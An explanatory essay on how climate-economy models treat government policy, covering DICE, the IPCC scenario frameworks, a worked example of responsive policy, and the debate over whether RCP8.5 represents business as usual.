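# Fixed and Responsive Policy in Climate–Economy Models, and What AI Forecasters Can Learn from Them

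## What a climate–economy model is and where policy enters it

Climate–economy models, which researchers usually call integrated assessment models, link the economy, energy use, greenhouse gas emissions and the climate in one set of equations. Governments and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, use them to compare possible climate policies and estimate their costs. A typical simulation runs to the end of the century. Warming over that period depends heavily on government policies, so the modeller must either specify those policies in advance or have the model calculate them.

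Most climate–economy modellers have either fixed the policy in advance or had the computer search for the best one. A few have instead built models in which people experience warming and policy changes in response. Forecasters of catastrophic risk from AI face a similar choice, because that risk depends partly on how governments and companies react as AI systems become more capable.

### The parts of the model

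The IPCC's *Annex III*, the methods annex to its 2022 report on cutting emissions, distinguishes two classes of model. Cost–benefit models are small and compare the cost of cutting emissions with the harm from warming. Process-based models are large and trace emissions to the power stations, vehicles, buildings and farms that produce them.

The small models are easier to understand in full. The best known is DICE (the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which the economist William Nordhaus first published in 1992. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) describes the 2016 version, which moves forward in five-year steps. Each step runs roughly as follows.

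Production comes first. Output is Y = A·Kᵅ·L¹⁻ᵅ, where K is the stock of capital, L is population and A is productivity. Producing that output causes emissions:

E = σ(1 − μ)Y + emissions from land use

Here σ is carbon intensity, the emissions per unit of output when nobody tries to cut them, and μ is the share of those emissions that people avoid. When μ = 1, only land-use emissions remain. The carbon spreads among the atmosphere, the upper ocean and the deep ocean. The part that stays in the atmosphere traps heat, which warms the air and, more slowly, the water.

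Warming damages the economy. DICE multiplies output by 1/(1 + π₁T + π₂T²), where T is the temperature rise and π₁ and π₂ are constants that the modeller estimates. This fraction shrinks as T grows. Cutting emissions also costs a share of output, which rises with μ. People consume part of what remains and invest the rest in new capital, and the model repeats the calculation for the next five years.

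The model calculates some of these quantities from its equations, and economists call these endogenous. Exogenous quantities are supplied in advance as lists of numbers, one for each period. In DICE the capital stock, the three stores of carbon and the two temperatures are endogenous. Population, productivity, carbon intensity and land-use emissions are exogenous, so nothing that happens inside the model can alter them. Four degrees of warming, for example, makes people poorer but does not change the population.

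The process-based models behind the IPCC's scenarios include MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM, REMIND-MAgPIE and GCAM. Some solve for every period at once, as though everyone already knew future prices and technologies. Others solve one period at a time, without information about the next. They simulate the climate with a small substitute model called an emulator, because nobody could run a full climate model for thousands of scenarios.

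Process-based models are detailed, but the IPCC notes that, with few exceptions, they do not "close the loop" between climate damage and economic activity. In most of them, warming therefore does not make the world poorer. Cost–benefit models do include this effect, but they reduce every kind of harm to a formula with two or three constants. The IPCC thinks the difficulty of fully expressing climate damage in money may be the most important limitation of integrated assessment models, and it directs that criticism mostly at cost–benefit models.

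### Where policy enters

Policy enters DICE through a single number, μ. It very often enters the process-based models through a carbon price, which in ordinary use means the rate of a carbon tax or the price of a permit to emit. IPCC's *Annex I* (2022), the glossary to the same report, adds that many models use the carbon price as a proxy for the level of effort in climate policy. A price of $100 a tonne in a model can therefore stand for a mixture of efficiency standards, subsidies and bans with about the same combined effect as a $100 tax. In DICE, a given μ also implies a particular carbon tax, because the tax has to equal the cost of avoiding the last tonne.

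Policy is exogenous when the modeller sets it from outside and nothing in the model can change it. For example, *Taking stock of national climate policies* fed the climate policies of individual countries into nine global and ten national models and computed the emissions that would follow. This is a sensible way to find out what a set of laws would achieve if governments kept to them, but it cannot show whether governments will do so or what laws they will pass next.

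Optimal policy is the policy that maximises a stated measure of welfare, and DICE computes μ in this way. An optimum describes what should happen, since it comes from a search for the best outcome that includes no voters, parties or ministries. It could be called endogenous because it comes out of the equations, but it is clearer to keep that word for policy that the model derives from its other variables to describe how people behave. The model does this with a response function, a rule that gives the amount of policy that follows from a signal such as observed warming or public opinion.

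The process-based models often combine the first two methods. According to the IPCC, most studies apply a fixed set of near-term policies, such as countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement, and then compute the cheapest way to reach a long-term climate target that the modeller has chosen.

The IPCC also uses "endogenous" for measures such as solar power or electric heating when their uptake is part of a model's own dynamics. This can be confusing, because a model can have endogenous technology without endogenous policy. For example, it can calculate how many solar panels are installed in response to a carbon price that the modeller entered by hand.

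People who build models with a response function regard this as a serious gap. *Generative AI for climate governance and acceptability-constrained policy design* argues that traditional integrated assessment models take the implementation of policy as given and overlook the social dynamics that decide whether a policy survives. *Charting pathways to climate change mitigation in a coupled socio-climate model* makes a similar point about climate models proper, which take a specified path of emissions as input. The people who drew up those paths considered economic and social conditions, but the paths cannot change in response to the modelled climate. *Climate-denying rumor propagation in a coupled socio-climate model* adds that real emissions increasingly do respond to climate change, because populations and institutions react to it. All three papers offer a model meant to fill the gap, so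 the researchers have an interest in its being large. But the IPCC's own account of how modellers handle policy is largely consistent with their claim that the gap exists.

### Baselines, scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a consistent account of a possible future, usually without a probability attached. The IPCC states that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". It defines a projection, the usual term for a model's output, as conditional on assumptions that may or may not come true.

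To measure what a policy does, modellers need a run without it, called the baseline or reference scenario. Definitions differ on which policies this run leaves out. The IPCC (2014) defined baseline scenarios as assuming no mitigation policy beyond what was already in force, legislated or planned. The 2022 glossary also allows futures with no climate policy at all, and the methods annex says that no standard definition exists. "Business as usual", an older name for a future with current policies and recent trends, has been falling out of use. For comparing forecasts, the most useful definition of a no-policy baseline is a scenario in which governments adopt no further climate policy. Whichever definition a modeller uses, the baseline is what the 2014 glossary describes as a counterfactual construction, not a prediction.

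A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if a stated assumption holds, such as that governments adopt no further policy. An all-things-considered forecast includes the forecaster's own expectation of how people and governments will respond. A forecaster can consistently say that the world would warm by 4 °C without further policy and that they expect it to warm by 2.5 °C. Someone who hears only the first number, without its condition, will misunderstand what the forecaster expects.

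The two kinds are also hard to test, for different reasons. If governments act, nobody observes the no-policy world, so the forecast conditional on it cannot be scored. Modellers can run a hindcast, in which they run the model over past years and compare its output with what happened. But a model with exogenous policy needs the actual policies of those years as an input, so a good result supports its economics and physics but doesn't show whether the modeller could have predicted the policies. A hindcast of a model with endogenous policy also tests the response function.

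Forecasts of human affairs are also reflexive, meaning that people read them and act on them, which can change the outcome. The IPCC reports a similar concern that integrated assessment models, by covering only some of the relevant futures, may push society towards those futures without enough scrutiny.

### A worked example

A model with a single equation for warming is enough to show what difference a response makes. It is an illustration and not a projection. Let T be warming above the pre-industrial level and m the share of emissions that policy has cut. Then

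dT/dt = a(1 − m)

The world warms by *a* °C a year if emissions are not cut, and stops warming if they are cut completely. The equation assumes that warming is roughly proportional to all the carbon dioxide people have emitted so far, a relationship the IPCC finds in both observations and models. The Open Risk Manual's *Transient Climate Response to Cumulative CO2 Emissions*, an online reference page, gives the IPCC's best estimate as 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. Using a round figure of 40 billion tonnes of emissions a year, *a* is 0.018. Actual emissions are somewhat higher, and the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* puts this year's total at 43.3 billion tonnes. The run starts at 1.4 °C of warming, close to the present level, and lasts 75 years. It ignores methane, economic growth and many other factors.

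Under exogenous policy, if m stays at zero, T ends at 1.4 + 75 × 0.018 = 2.75 °C. If m instead rises linearly from zero to one over 50 years, the world emits half the usual amount during that time and nothing afterwards. This adds 25 years' worth of warming, or 0.45 °C, so T ends at 1.85 °C.

Now let policy respond to warming, with m = g(T − 1.4). The number g is the share of emissions that people cut for each further degree. If g is 1, another half a degree brings a cut of 50%. Warming raises m, and a higher m slows the warming, so the curve flattens as it rises:

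T = 1.4 + (1 − e^(−agt))/g

where t is the number of years since the start. After 75 years this gives 2.38 °C for g = 0.5, 2.14 °C for g = 1 and 1.87 °C for g = 2.

Then suppose the climate turns out to be twice as sensitive, so that a is 0.036. This change is large but not outlandish, since the top of the IPCC's likely range is 2.3 times the bottom.

| Policy | T after 75 years, a = 0.018 | T after 75 years, a = 0.036 | Difference |
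|---|---|---|---|
| No cuts | 2.75 °C | 4.10 °C | 1.35 °C |
| Straight-line cut to zero over 50 years | 1.85 °C | 2.30 °C | 0.45 °C |
| Response, g = 0.5 | 2.38 °C | 2.88 °C | 0.50 °C |
| Response, g = 1 | 2.14 °C | 2.33 °C | 0.19 °C |
| Response, g = 2 | 1.87 °C | 1.90 °C | 0.03 °C |

At the original value of a, the straight-line cut and the strongest response end within 0.02 °C of each other, so a reader could not tell from those two results which model had fixed its policy beforehand. When a is doubled, the fixed schedule stays the same while the world heats twice as fast, so the added warming doubles exactly, from 0.45 to 0.90 °C. In the responsive model, the faster warming brings faster cuts, which cancel most of the increase.

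In the formula, T gradually approaches a ceiling of 1.4 + 1/g, the temperature at which people have cut all emissions. The physical constant a affects how soon the world gets near that ceiling, but not how high it is.

So a response reduces the effect of physical uncertainty, but the result now depends on g. Over the IPCC's likely range, the no-policy result runs from 2.21 to 3.29 °C, a spread of about 1.1 °C. With g = 1, it runs only from 1.96 to 2.25 °C, a spread of 0.3 °C. With the physics held at its best estimate, raising g from 0.5 to 2 shifts the result by 0.5 °C, though that range for g is made up and a narrower one would shift the result less. An all-things-considered forecast has to put probabilities on g. Someone who took the physics as settled and thought g was equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 2 would expect 2.13 °C, while still agreeing that the no-policy result is 2.75 °C.

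The example assumes that people respond at once, in proportion to global temperature, and never lose interest or reverse a law, so it doesn't show that policy damps warming this way in the real world. If policy depends mainly on something else, such as the price of solar panels or who wins elections, a more sensitive climate may not lead to larger emissions cuts, and most of the damping disappears.

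Measuring g is hard partly because m is a cut relative to a world without the policy, which nobody can observe. According to the Global Carbon Project, total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before. Emissions are now about 13% below where they would have been if the earlier growth rate had continued, but there has been no cut relative to the constant emissions that the worked example uses as its baseline.

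Even with an agreed baseline, a modeller would have to separate emissions cuts made because of warming from those that happened for other reasons. The Global Carbon Project expects fossil emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026 and attributes this to the growth of solar and wind power and the conflict in Iran. Oil accounts for much of the fall, probably as a short-term reaction to the energy shock. A modeller who fitted g to that year's figures would mistake the conflict's effect on emissions for a response to warming.

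## Policy fixed in advance as a scenario

Most climate projections start from scenarios whose developers decided in advance what governments would do, which avoids having to measure how people respond to warming. The IPCC set this pattern in the 1990s. Researchers have since redesigned much of the scenario system, but they still treat policy as an input.

### The 1996 request

At its September 1996 plenary in Mexico City, the IPCC decided to develop a new set of emissions scenarios, which it published in 2000 as the Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (SRES). In the first sentence of the terms of reference, the IPCC asked for scenarios that "assume no additional climate policy initiatives", without giving a reason.

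*Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, traces the rule against including climate policy in IPCC scenarios to the early 1990s. The IPCC's first set, from 1990, included some scenarios with climate policy and some without. For the 1992 set, the IPCC asked only for scenarios without it, and it did the same in its 1996 request.

The SRES writing team began with four storylines arranged along two axes, global or regional and economic or environmental. A1 describes a globalising world focused on economic growth, and A2 a divided world with much the same priority. B1 is global and environmental, and B2 regional and environmental. Six modelling groups then turned the storylines into numbers for population, income, technology and emissions. They produced 40 scenarios, because several groups worked on each storyline and 13 scenarios covered variations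 in energy technology.

Carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 ranged in the scenarios from less than 6 to more than 40 billion tonnes of carbon, or from roughly the 1990 level to almost seven times as much. Climate policy accounts for none of that range, so a world without it could turn out in very different ways. The IPCC said that the set contained no "best guess" or "business-as-usual" scenario.

The writing team also had to decide what counted as climate policy. The IPCC excluded any scenario that explicitly assumed governments would implement the United Nations climate convention or meet the targets of the Kyoto Protocol, which governments adopted in 1997 while the team was at work. Scenarios could include policies with other aims, even if those policies changed emissions. In these scenarios, a city could build a metro to relieve congestion but not to cut carbon dioxide. The IPCC acknowledged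 "a great deal of ambiguity" in distinguishing policies aimed at the climate from those aimed at sustainable development in general.

Both the software and the terms of reference limited how responsive the design could be. Some integrated assessment models of the time already let climate impacts affect the causes of emissions, as the IPCC noted in the report. But a model in which warming slows the economy still needs a further rule before warming can change a law, and the terms of reference excluded any new climate laws.

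### Separating the atmosphere from society

In the SRES work, energy and economic modellers first produced emissions scenarios, then climate modellers computed the warming, and only then could other researchers study its effects on crops or coastlines. In 2006 the IPCC handed the development of new scenarios to the research community and kept a facilitating role. Many of the same people continued the work. According to *Scenarios*, two of the three founders of the consortium that took over the coordination were SRES authors.

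The researchers first picked four representative concentration pathways (RCPs) from the published literature. Each gives greenhouse gas concentrations over the century and is named for the radiative forcing it reaches by about 2100: 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 or 8.5 watts per square metre. Radiative forcing is the additional energy the Earth takes up because of changes such as greenhouse gas pollution. According to CICERO's *A guide to Representative Concentration Pathways*, an introduction from a climate research centre in Oslo, fixing these pathways let climate modellers begin their simulations while others were still developing the socioeconomic scenarios.

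Those scenarios became the shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs). There are five: sustainability (SSP1), a middle road (SSP2), regional rivalry (SSP3), inequality (SSP4) and fossil-fuelled development (SSP5). Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues (2017), in *The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, describe how researchers built them:

1. Expert teams wrote a narrative for each pathway.
2. Other groups of five to ten people turned the narratives into tables of assumptions for the models, such as how quickly a technology improves.
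3. Demographers and economists projected population, education, urbanisation and income.
4. Six integrated assessment models used these projections to compute energy use, land use and emissions with no new climate policy. The researchers chose one model's run as the representative, or "marker", for each pathway.
5. The modellers ran the pathways again with a limit on radiative forcing in 2100.

The runs in step 4 are the baselines. Their carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 range from about 25 to more than 120 billion tonnes a year, and the climate news site Carbon Brief puts the resulting warming at 3.1 to 5.1 °C.

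Step 5 combines the socioeconomic pathways with the levels of forcing. *A new scenario framework for Climate Change Research* (van Vuuren, Kriegler and colleagues, 2014) arranges the combinations in a grid, with forcing on one axis and the pathways on the other. But a pathway and a forcing level don't determine which countries act, when they start or what tools they use. The modellers therefore added shared policy assumptions, which specify the goals of climate policy, the measures governments use and the obstacles they meet. In one set, all countries might adopt a common carbon price at once. In another, some regions might stay out of any agreement until 2040, or forests might be exempt because nobody can enforce a carbon price there.

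These policy assumptions have to fit the pathway. A world of hostile regional blocs, for example, can't sensibly have a global carbon market. Modellers decide whether a policy belongs to the pathway or to the policy assumptions by asking whether governments would adopt it if they weren't concerned about the climate. A renewable energy target meant to reduce fuel imports is part of the pathway, and any tightening of it to cut emissions is a policy assumption. This line is clearer than the one the SRES team had struggled to draw, although many real laws have both motives.

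### One pairing in detail

*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes a Low scenario for the next IPCC report. It follows the middle-road pathway, SSP2, and must keep warming below 2 °C with a probability above 66%. The scenario also prescribes much of the policy. Emissions in 2030 roughly match countries' current pledges. Carbon prices start higher in rich countries than in poor ones and converge on a single world price by 2070, about when net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero.

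The size of the carbon price comes out of a search for the cheapest way to meet the target. In simplified form, a model that sees the whole century at once chooses the emissions cut aₜ in each year t so as to minimise

Σ Cₜ(aₜ)/(1 + r)ᵗ, subject to Σ (eₜ − aₜ) ≤ B

where Cₜ is the cost of the cuts, r is the discount rate, eₜ is what emissions would be without the policy and B is the total that the target allows. If the last tonne avoided cost more in one year than in another, after discounting, the model could save money by moving some of the cuts. At the cheapest solution no such saving remains, so the carbon price follows

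pₜ = p₀(1 + r)ᵗ

With a discount rate of 5%, a price of $50 a tonne in 2030 would grow to about $350 by 2070. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the Low scenario, where prices also differ by region.) In models that solve one period at a time, the modeller instead enters a path for the price, checks the resulting emissions and adjusts the price until emissions meet the target.

Temperature doesn't appear in either equation, so the model would produce the same carbon price even if the climate turned out to be twice as sensitive. The modeller would have to reduce B and run the model again. That would change the target, but it would not simulate governments noticing and responding to the extra warming.

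The price then applies to every part of the model that emits. For land use, the supplement to *The marker quantification of the shared socioeconomic pathway 2* describes a shortcut in an earlier version of the model behind the Low scenario. The modellers ran a separate land-use model at every combination of eleven carbon prices, from zero to $1,000 a tonne, and six bioenergy prices, which produced 66 possible courses of land use for each socioeconomic pathway. The energy model selects and combines these to find the cheapest plan, so the tradeoff between growing fuel crops and cutting emissions from land is part of the calculation.

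The required carbon price depends heavily on the society the modeller assumes. Riahi and colleagues found that the price needed to reach 2.6 watts per square metre differed by about a factor of three between the marker scenarios. In the pathways where cutting emissions is hardest, many models could not reach that level. These failures partly reflect assumptions about politics and technology, so they don't show that the target is physically impossible.

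The pairing also shows how much warming the policy prevents. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the new scenarios through a simple climate model. Under the Low scenario, the world emits a net 673 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100 and warms by 1.8 °C above the pre-industrial level. When SSP2 instead keeps the policies of 2025, the world emits 2,814 billion tonnes and warms by 2.9 °C. The stronger policy therefore prevents about 1.1 °C of warming, though some of that difference may come from the models rather than the policy, because different modelling groups produced the two emissions paths.

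### The case for fixing policy

One reason to fix policy in advance is to give analysts a shared baseline. In the worked example of the previous section, cutting emissions in a straight line to zero over 50 years prevents 0.90 °C of warming compared with no cuts. It prevents only 0.29 °C compared with the world in which people respond to warming at the middle strength (g = 1), because they would have made many of the cuts anyway. Both figures are correct for their baselines, but the second baseline depends on a guess about future politics. Two analysts with different guesses would credit the same law with different effects. With a fixed baseline, they can at least agree on what they are comparing the law with.

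Researchers who study the effects of warming face a similar problem. They use the projected climate and the scenario's population and land use to estimate the harm. If the scenario had already reduced harvests because of warming, they would count that loss twice. Van Vuuren and colleagues give this as one reason for leaving climate impacts out. Their other reason is that integrated assessment models cover only some of the impacts, so including them would give a partial and somewhat arbitrary result.

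Fixed policy also lets separate teams use each other's results. If policy responded to warming, and each climate model were connected to the same response rule, the models that warm fastest would set off the largest emissions cuts, and every model would end up with different emissions. Climate scientists could then no longer treat the spread between models as a measure of disagreement about physics. They also could not easily reuse the results. At present, a researcher can combine one computationally intensive climate simulation with any socioeconomic pathway that leads to about the same forcing.

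In the previous round, the emissions data dated from 2015 and the last climate model runs from 2020, so several of the projected years were already over when the results appeared. Running the economic and climate models together would probably have taken even longer.

The IPCC probably also had a political reason for fixing policy in advance, although it did not state one in the terms of reference. Its members are governments, and they have to accept its reports. A scenario with responsive policy would have to state which of them would tighten their laws after a run of heatwaves. Governments can much more easily accept assumptions that nobody presents as a prediction.

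This last argument is weaker than the others. Leaving out the Kyoto targets was itself a choice with political content, since governments had agreed to them before the scenarios came out. Since 2006 researchers, rather than the IPCC, have developed the scenarios, and they do make judgements about individual countries. Van Vuuren and colleagues let the effort to cut emissions differ between regions in the first few decades, partly because of the roles that countries play today.

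The arguments about measurement and shared work give climate modellers and people evaluating a carbon tax strong reasons to want fixed policy, but they don't apply to every use. A city planning its sea defences needs to know how much warming to expect, which depends partly on how governments are likely to respond.

### No channel from warming back to policy

In this system, the pathway and the policy assumptions determine emissions, which determine warming, which in turn determines the harm that impact researchers estimate. That harm does not change the pathway or the policy assumptions, so even in a baseline that reaches 5 °C, no government adopts a new climate law in response. Riahi and colleagues state that their scenarios, like the vast majority in the literature, leave out the effects of climate change on the drivers of emissions.

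Two links from warming back to emissions are missing. Warming could change emissions directly, by slowing economic growth or increasing the use of air conditioning, and it could change them through politics. The political effect might go in either direction, since a government that has just paid for a disaster could have more reason to cut emissions but less money to do it. Adding the missing links would therefore not necessarily lower the projected warming.

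Van Vuuren and colleagues judge all their scenarios plausible on the assumption that climate change has no impacts, and they say this assumption matters most for the high scenarios, where warming is greatest. This is a conditional forecast without a probability, and nobody expects the condition to hold, because climate change already has impacts.

Fixed policy also affects the range of possible outcomes. In Hausfather's calculation, the highest of the new scenarios leads to 2.6 to 4.4 °C of warming in 2100, depending on how the climate responds to the emissions. Governments follow the same policies at both ends of that range. A policy response like the one in the worked example would make the upper end less likely than the calculation implies.

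### The 2026 scenarios

The scenarios that Van Vuuren and colleagues published in April 2026 will be used in the next IPCC assessment. They belong to the seventh phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP7), in which climate modelling groups around the world run the same experiments. As Hausfather explains, the set no longer includes baselines without any climate policy. The scenarios start from existing policies and assume that governments weaken, keep or strengthen them. The emissions and warming figures below are Hausfather's central estimates.

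| Scenario | What governments do | Pathway | Net CO₂, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Roll back current policies | SSP3 | 3,820 | 3.3 °C |
| High-to-Low | Do little until the second half of the century, then cut rapidly to net zero by 2100 | SSP5 | 2,566 | 2.8 °C |
| Medium | Keep the policies of 2025 | SSP2 | 2,814 | 2.9 °C |
| Medium-to-Low | Keep current policies until 2040, then cut gradually to net zero by 2100 | SSP2 | 1,757 | 2.3 °C |
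| Low | Strengthen policy to stay likely below 2 °C | SSP2 | 673 | 1.8 °C |
| Low-to-Negative | Cut later than in Very Low, then remove carbon on a very large scale | SSP2 | 384 | 1.7 °C |
| Very Low | Cut as fast as is plausible | SSP1 | 310 | 1.6 °C |

The Medium scenario now serves much of the baseline's purpose. It includes only policies that governments are officially implementing and leaves out pledges and net-zero announcements that no policy supports. Its developers warn that it should not be considered the most likely outcome. They assign no probabilities to the seven scenarios, a decision that other researchers dispute. The High scenario is well below RCP8.5, previously the highest pathway, and the developers say it is neither "business as usual" nor a no-policy reference for the other scenarios.

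Comparing scenarios does not always isolate the effect of policy. High and High-to-Low differ in the societies they describe from the beginning, as well as in their later climate policy. The developers based High on a world of regional rivalry, where adapting to climate change is hardest. They based High-to-Low on the rich, technologically advanced world of SSP5, because a sudden turn towards climate policy is easier to imagine there. The half a degree between the two scenarios therefore cannot be attributed to the late cuts alone.

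In two of the seven scenarios, the written storyline has governments react to warming. Van Vuuren and colleagues suggest that the turn in High-to-Low could come from "climate policy based on observed impacts". In Medium-to-Low, political resistance weakens as the damage becomes more visible and clean technology gets cheaper. But the developers told the modelling teams to leave climate impacts out of every run, so the models contain no damage for governments to react to. The developers chose the timing of each turn. Even in a climate model that warms twice as fast, the turn in Medium-to-Low would not come until 2040.

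None of the seven scenarios, then, has a response function that adjusts policy to warming. Most of the new climate simulations will take carbon dioxide emissions as input instead of fixed concentrations, so warming can leave more of the gas in the air, for instance because forests and oceans absorb less. This change restores a physical feedback that could be mistaken for a policy response, but human emissions still follow the prescribed path.

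After 2100 the developers stop using economic models and draw the emissions curves directly, out to 2500. In the High scenario, emissions stay slightly above their 2100 level until 2180, then fall in a straight line to zero over the next century. By then the world is heading for about 6 °C of warming. The developers chose the curves so that temperatures would eventually stabilise, which helps scientists who study ice sheets and sea level.

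Van Vuuren and colleagues encourage modellers to produce versions of the scenarios that include climate impacts, partly to test whether those impacts would substantially change global emissions. In such a version, heat could reduce harvests or slow economic growth. Governments would still follow the prescribed policies unless the modellers also added a rule for how governments react.

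## How the RCP8.5 baseline came to be read as a forecast

A no-policy baseline projects what would happen without climate policy, but people who reuse its numbers can omit that condition. This happened with RCP8.5, the highest of the four representative concentration pathways. Its developers published it in 2011 as a high-end no-policy case. Within a few years, many researchers and journalists were presenting it as the world's likely future.

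### What its developers assumed

Emissions in RCP8.5 are very high because the scenario assumes that governments adopt no climate policy, population grows very fast, technology improves slowly, and people turn coal into vehicle fuel when oil runs short. Carbon dioxide emissions roughly triple by 2100. *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) puts coal use in 2100 at 6.5 times the 2019 level, while other estimates are nearer to five times. The IPCC's best estimate in 2013 was that these emissions would warm the world by 4.3 °C by the last two decades of the century, with a likely range of 3.2 to 5.4 °C (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026, *Factcheck*, Carbon Brief).

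The paper that introduced the four pathways put the forcing in RCP8.5 at about the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy and the 98th percentile of all published scenarios. It also stated that "no likelihood or preference is attached" to any of the pathways. The percentiles are not likelihoods either. Modellers choose which scenarios to publish, sometimes to explore an extreme, so a forcing at the 90th percentile does not have a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded.

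Detlef van Vuuren, who led that 2011 paper, later told Carbon Brief that without climate policy a forcing of 6 to 7 watts per square metre might be more likely than 8.5. The world can reach 6 to 7 with middling assumptions, with high population growth and low economic growth, or with the reverse, but it reaches 8.5 only if several factors are high together. More combinations therefore lead to the middle of the range than to the top, just as two dice can add up to seven in six ways but to twelve in only one.

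### How the condition dropped out

Anyone using RCP8.5 correctly had to keep in mind that it assumes governments adopt no climate policy, and that most futures without climate policy would still have lower emissions. Many users overlooked the second point, and some overlooked both.

Wording was part of the cause. Keywan Riahi and the other developers of RCP8.5 described it as "a high-emission business as usual scenario", meaning one at the high end of the possible baselines. Others repeated "business as usual" without "high-emission". Riahi told Carbon Brief that he wished he had been clearer.

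The design of the RCP set probably mattered more. All 40 SRES scenarios left out climate policy, so users could see how widely futures without it differ. Of the four RCPs, only RCP8.5 came from a model run without climate policy, so it was the obvious baseline for researchers comparing action with inaction. The socioeconomic pathways would have supplied a range of baselines, but they arrived in 2017, about five years late. Glen Peters, a researcher at CICERO, said in 2019 that only a "vanishingly small number" of modellers understood why the two sets existed.

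Hausfather says that "hundreds of different papers" called RCP8.5 business as usual after the IPCC's 2013 report. This is best taken as a rough figure, since he does not describe a systematic count. *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems* shows how the meaning changed. In it, coral reef researchers labelled RCP8.5 "business-as-usual" and explained that the scenario assumes no future attempt to cut emissions, but they didn't mention that it was an extreme case.

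The South Korean study *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors* describes RCP8.5 as what happens if current emissions continue. This description leaves out both qualifications and is wrong if read literally, because emissions triple in RCP8.5. The study then estimates what policy could achieve by comparing RCP8.5, with 4.8 °C of warming, to RCP4.5, with 2.8 °C. A 2010 paper on the design of the pathways had warned against this comparison. The pathways assume different populations and technologies, so policy does not account for the whole 2 °C difference.

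According to Hausfather, the US government's Fourth National Climate Assessment also prominently claimed that emissions were tracking RCP8.5. Peters replied that every scenario looks on track in its early years, because modellers start them all from the same base year.

### The dispute of 2020

In a January 2020 *Nature* comment, *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Hausfather and Peters asked people to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They argued that RCP8.5 had become less plausible every year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off. Shortly before, in an article written with the energy researcher Justin Ritchie, Hausfather had put warming under business as usual at about 3 °C, rather than 4 or 5 °C.

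Some climate scientists thought the complaint was minor or badly timed. The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt wrote on the blog RealClimate (2020) that he was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but found the change "not very substantive". Mann (2020) pointed out in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading* that a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed had already relied on Hausfather's earlier article while dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts.

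Others defended the scenario as a research tool. Scientific American quoted the climate scientist Bob Kopp, who found RCP8.5 very useful because "we would like to know how models simulate a 5C world". The effects of strong warming are also easier to distinguish from natural variation. And lower emissions might still produce high forcing if warming releases more carbon from soils and permafrost. Climate models run with the emissions behind RCP8.5, instead of its fixed concentrations, ended with 44 parts per million more carbon dioxide on average, and a forcing of about 8.75. These are good reasons to run a high scenario, and Hausfather had listed several of them in 2019, but they don't make the scenario likely.

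Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy went further and defended RCP8.5 as a description of where emissions were going. They added up all carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 and compared the total with each pathway. By 2020 the real total was within 1% of RCP8.5's. According to a summary by TABLE, a research platform on food systems, they also projected emissions to 2050, once with only the policies already in force and once with announced policies added. They concluded that RCP8.5 was a good match for both projections.

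The exchange ended without agreement that November. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *RCP8.5 is a problematic scenario for near-term emissions*, objected to using RCP8.5 even for the coming decades. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, replied that it was "neither problematic nor misleading".

Warming depends on cumulative emissions, so comparing them is reasonable, but a running total is slow to show a change in the trend. Suppose two countries start with equal annual emissions, which grow by 2% a year in both until growth stops in one of them after the eighth year. In the fifteenth year, that country emits 13% less than the other, but its total since the start is only 4% lower. An analyst looking only at the totals could easily think both countries were still on the same path.

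McSweeney and colleagues report that annual emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s and then flattened. Over the past decade, they report, emissions have been closer to RCP4.5. By Peters's argument, this doesn't show that the world will stay on RCP4.5 either. The time horizon also matters. Schwalm and colleagues compared RCP8.5 with current and announced policies only up to 2050, while the coal use that critics found hardest to believe comes at the end of the century. An insurer assessing flood risk for 2040 could accept Schwalm and colleagues' result and still reject RCP8.5 as a guide to 2100.

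Estimates of the probability of such high emissions also differed. Hausfather's 2019 article mentions a study co-authored by William Nordhaus, the economist behind DICE, that estimated a 35% chance of exceeding RCP8.5 by 2100. It also mentions a survey in which energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance, assuming no climate policy. If there were a one-in-five chance that governments would adopt no climate policy, and emissions could get that high only in that case, the overall chance implied by the survey would be 1%. In 2024, *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* compared the successor to RCP8.5 with probabilistic projections from the research institute Resources for the Future. In those projections, the chance that emissions in 2100 would exceed the successor scenario's was well below 1%.

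### The retirement of SSP5-8.5

That successor, SSP5-8.5, has the same forcing in 2100 but describes a different society, in which population peaks in 2050 and the economy grows very fast on fossil fuels. Of the five socioeconomic pathways, only SSP5 could produce emissions high enough to reach that forcing.

In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues left RCP8.5 out of the new scenario set. They wrote that such high emissions "have become implausible" because of trends in the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions, and they cited the 2020 comment by Hausfather and Peters in support. By "plausible" they mean having a non-negligible likelihood, which they acknowledge is a subjective judgement. They assigned no probabilities, so readers can't tell how unlikely a scenario had to be before they rejected it.

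Hausfather ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model, using the final emissions data from September 2026.

| | SSP5-8.5 | High (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| CO₂ emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | about 126 | 55 |
| Net CO₂, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | about 7,600 | 3,820 |
| Warming in 2100, central estimate | 4.6–4.7 °C | 3.3 °C |
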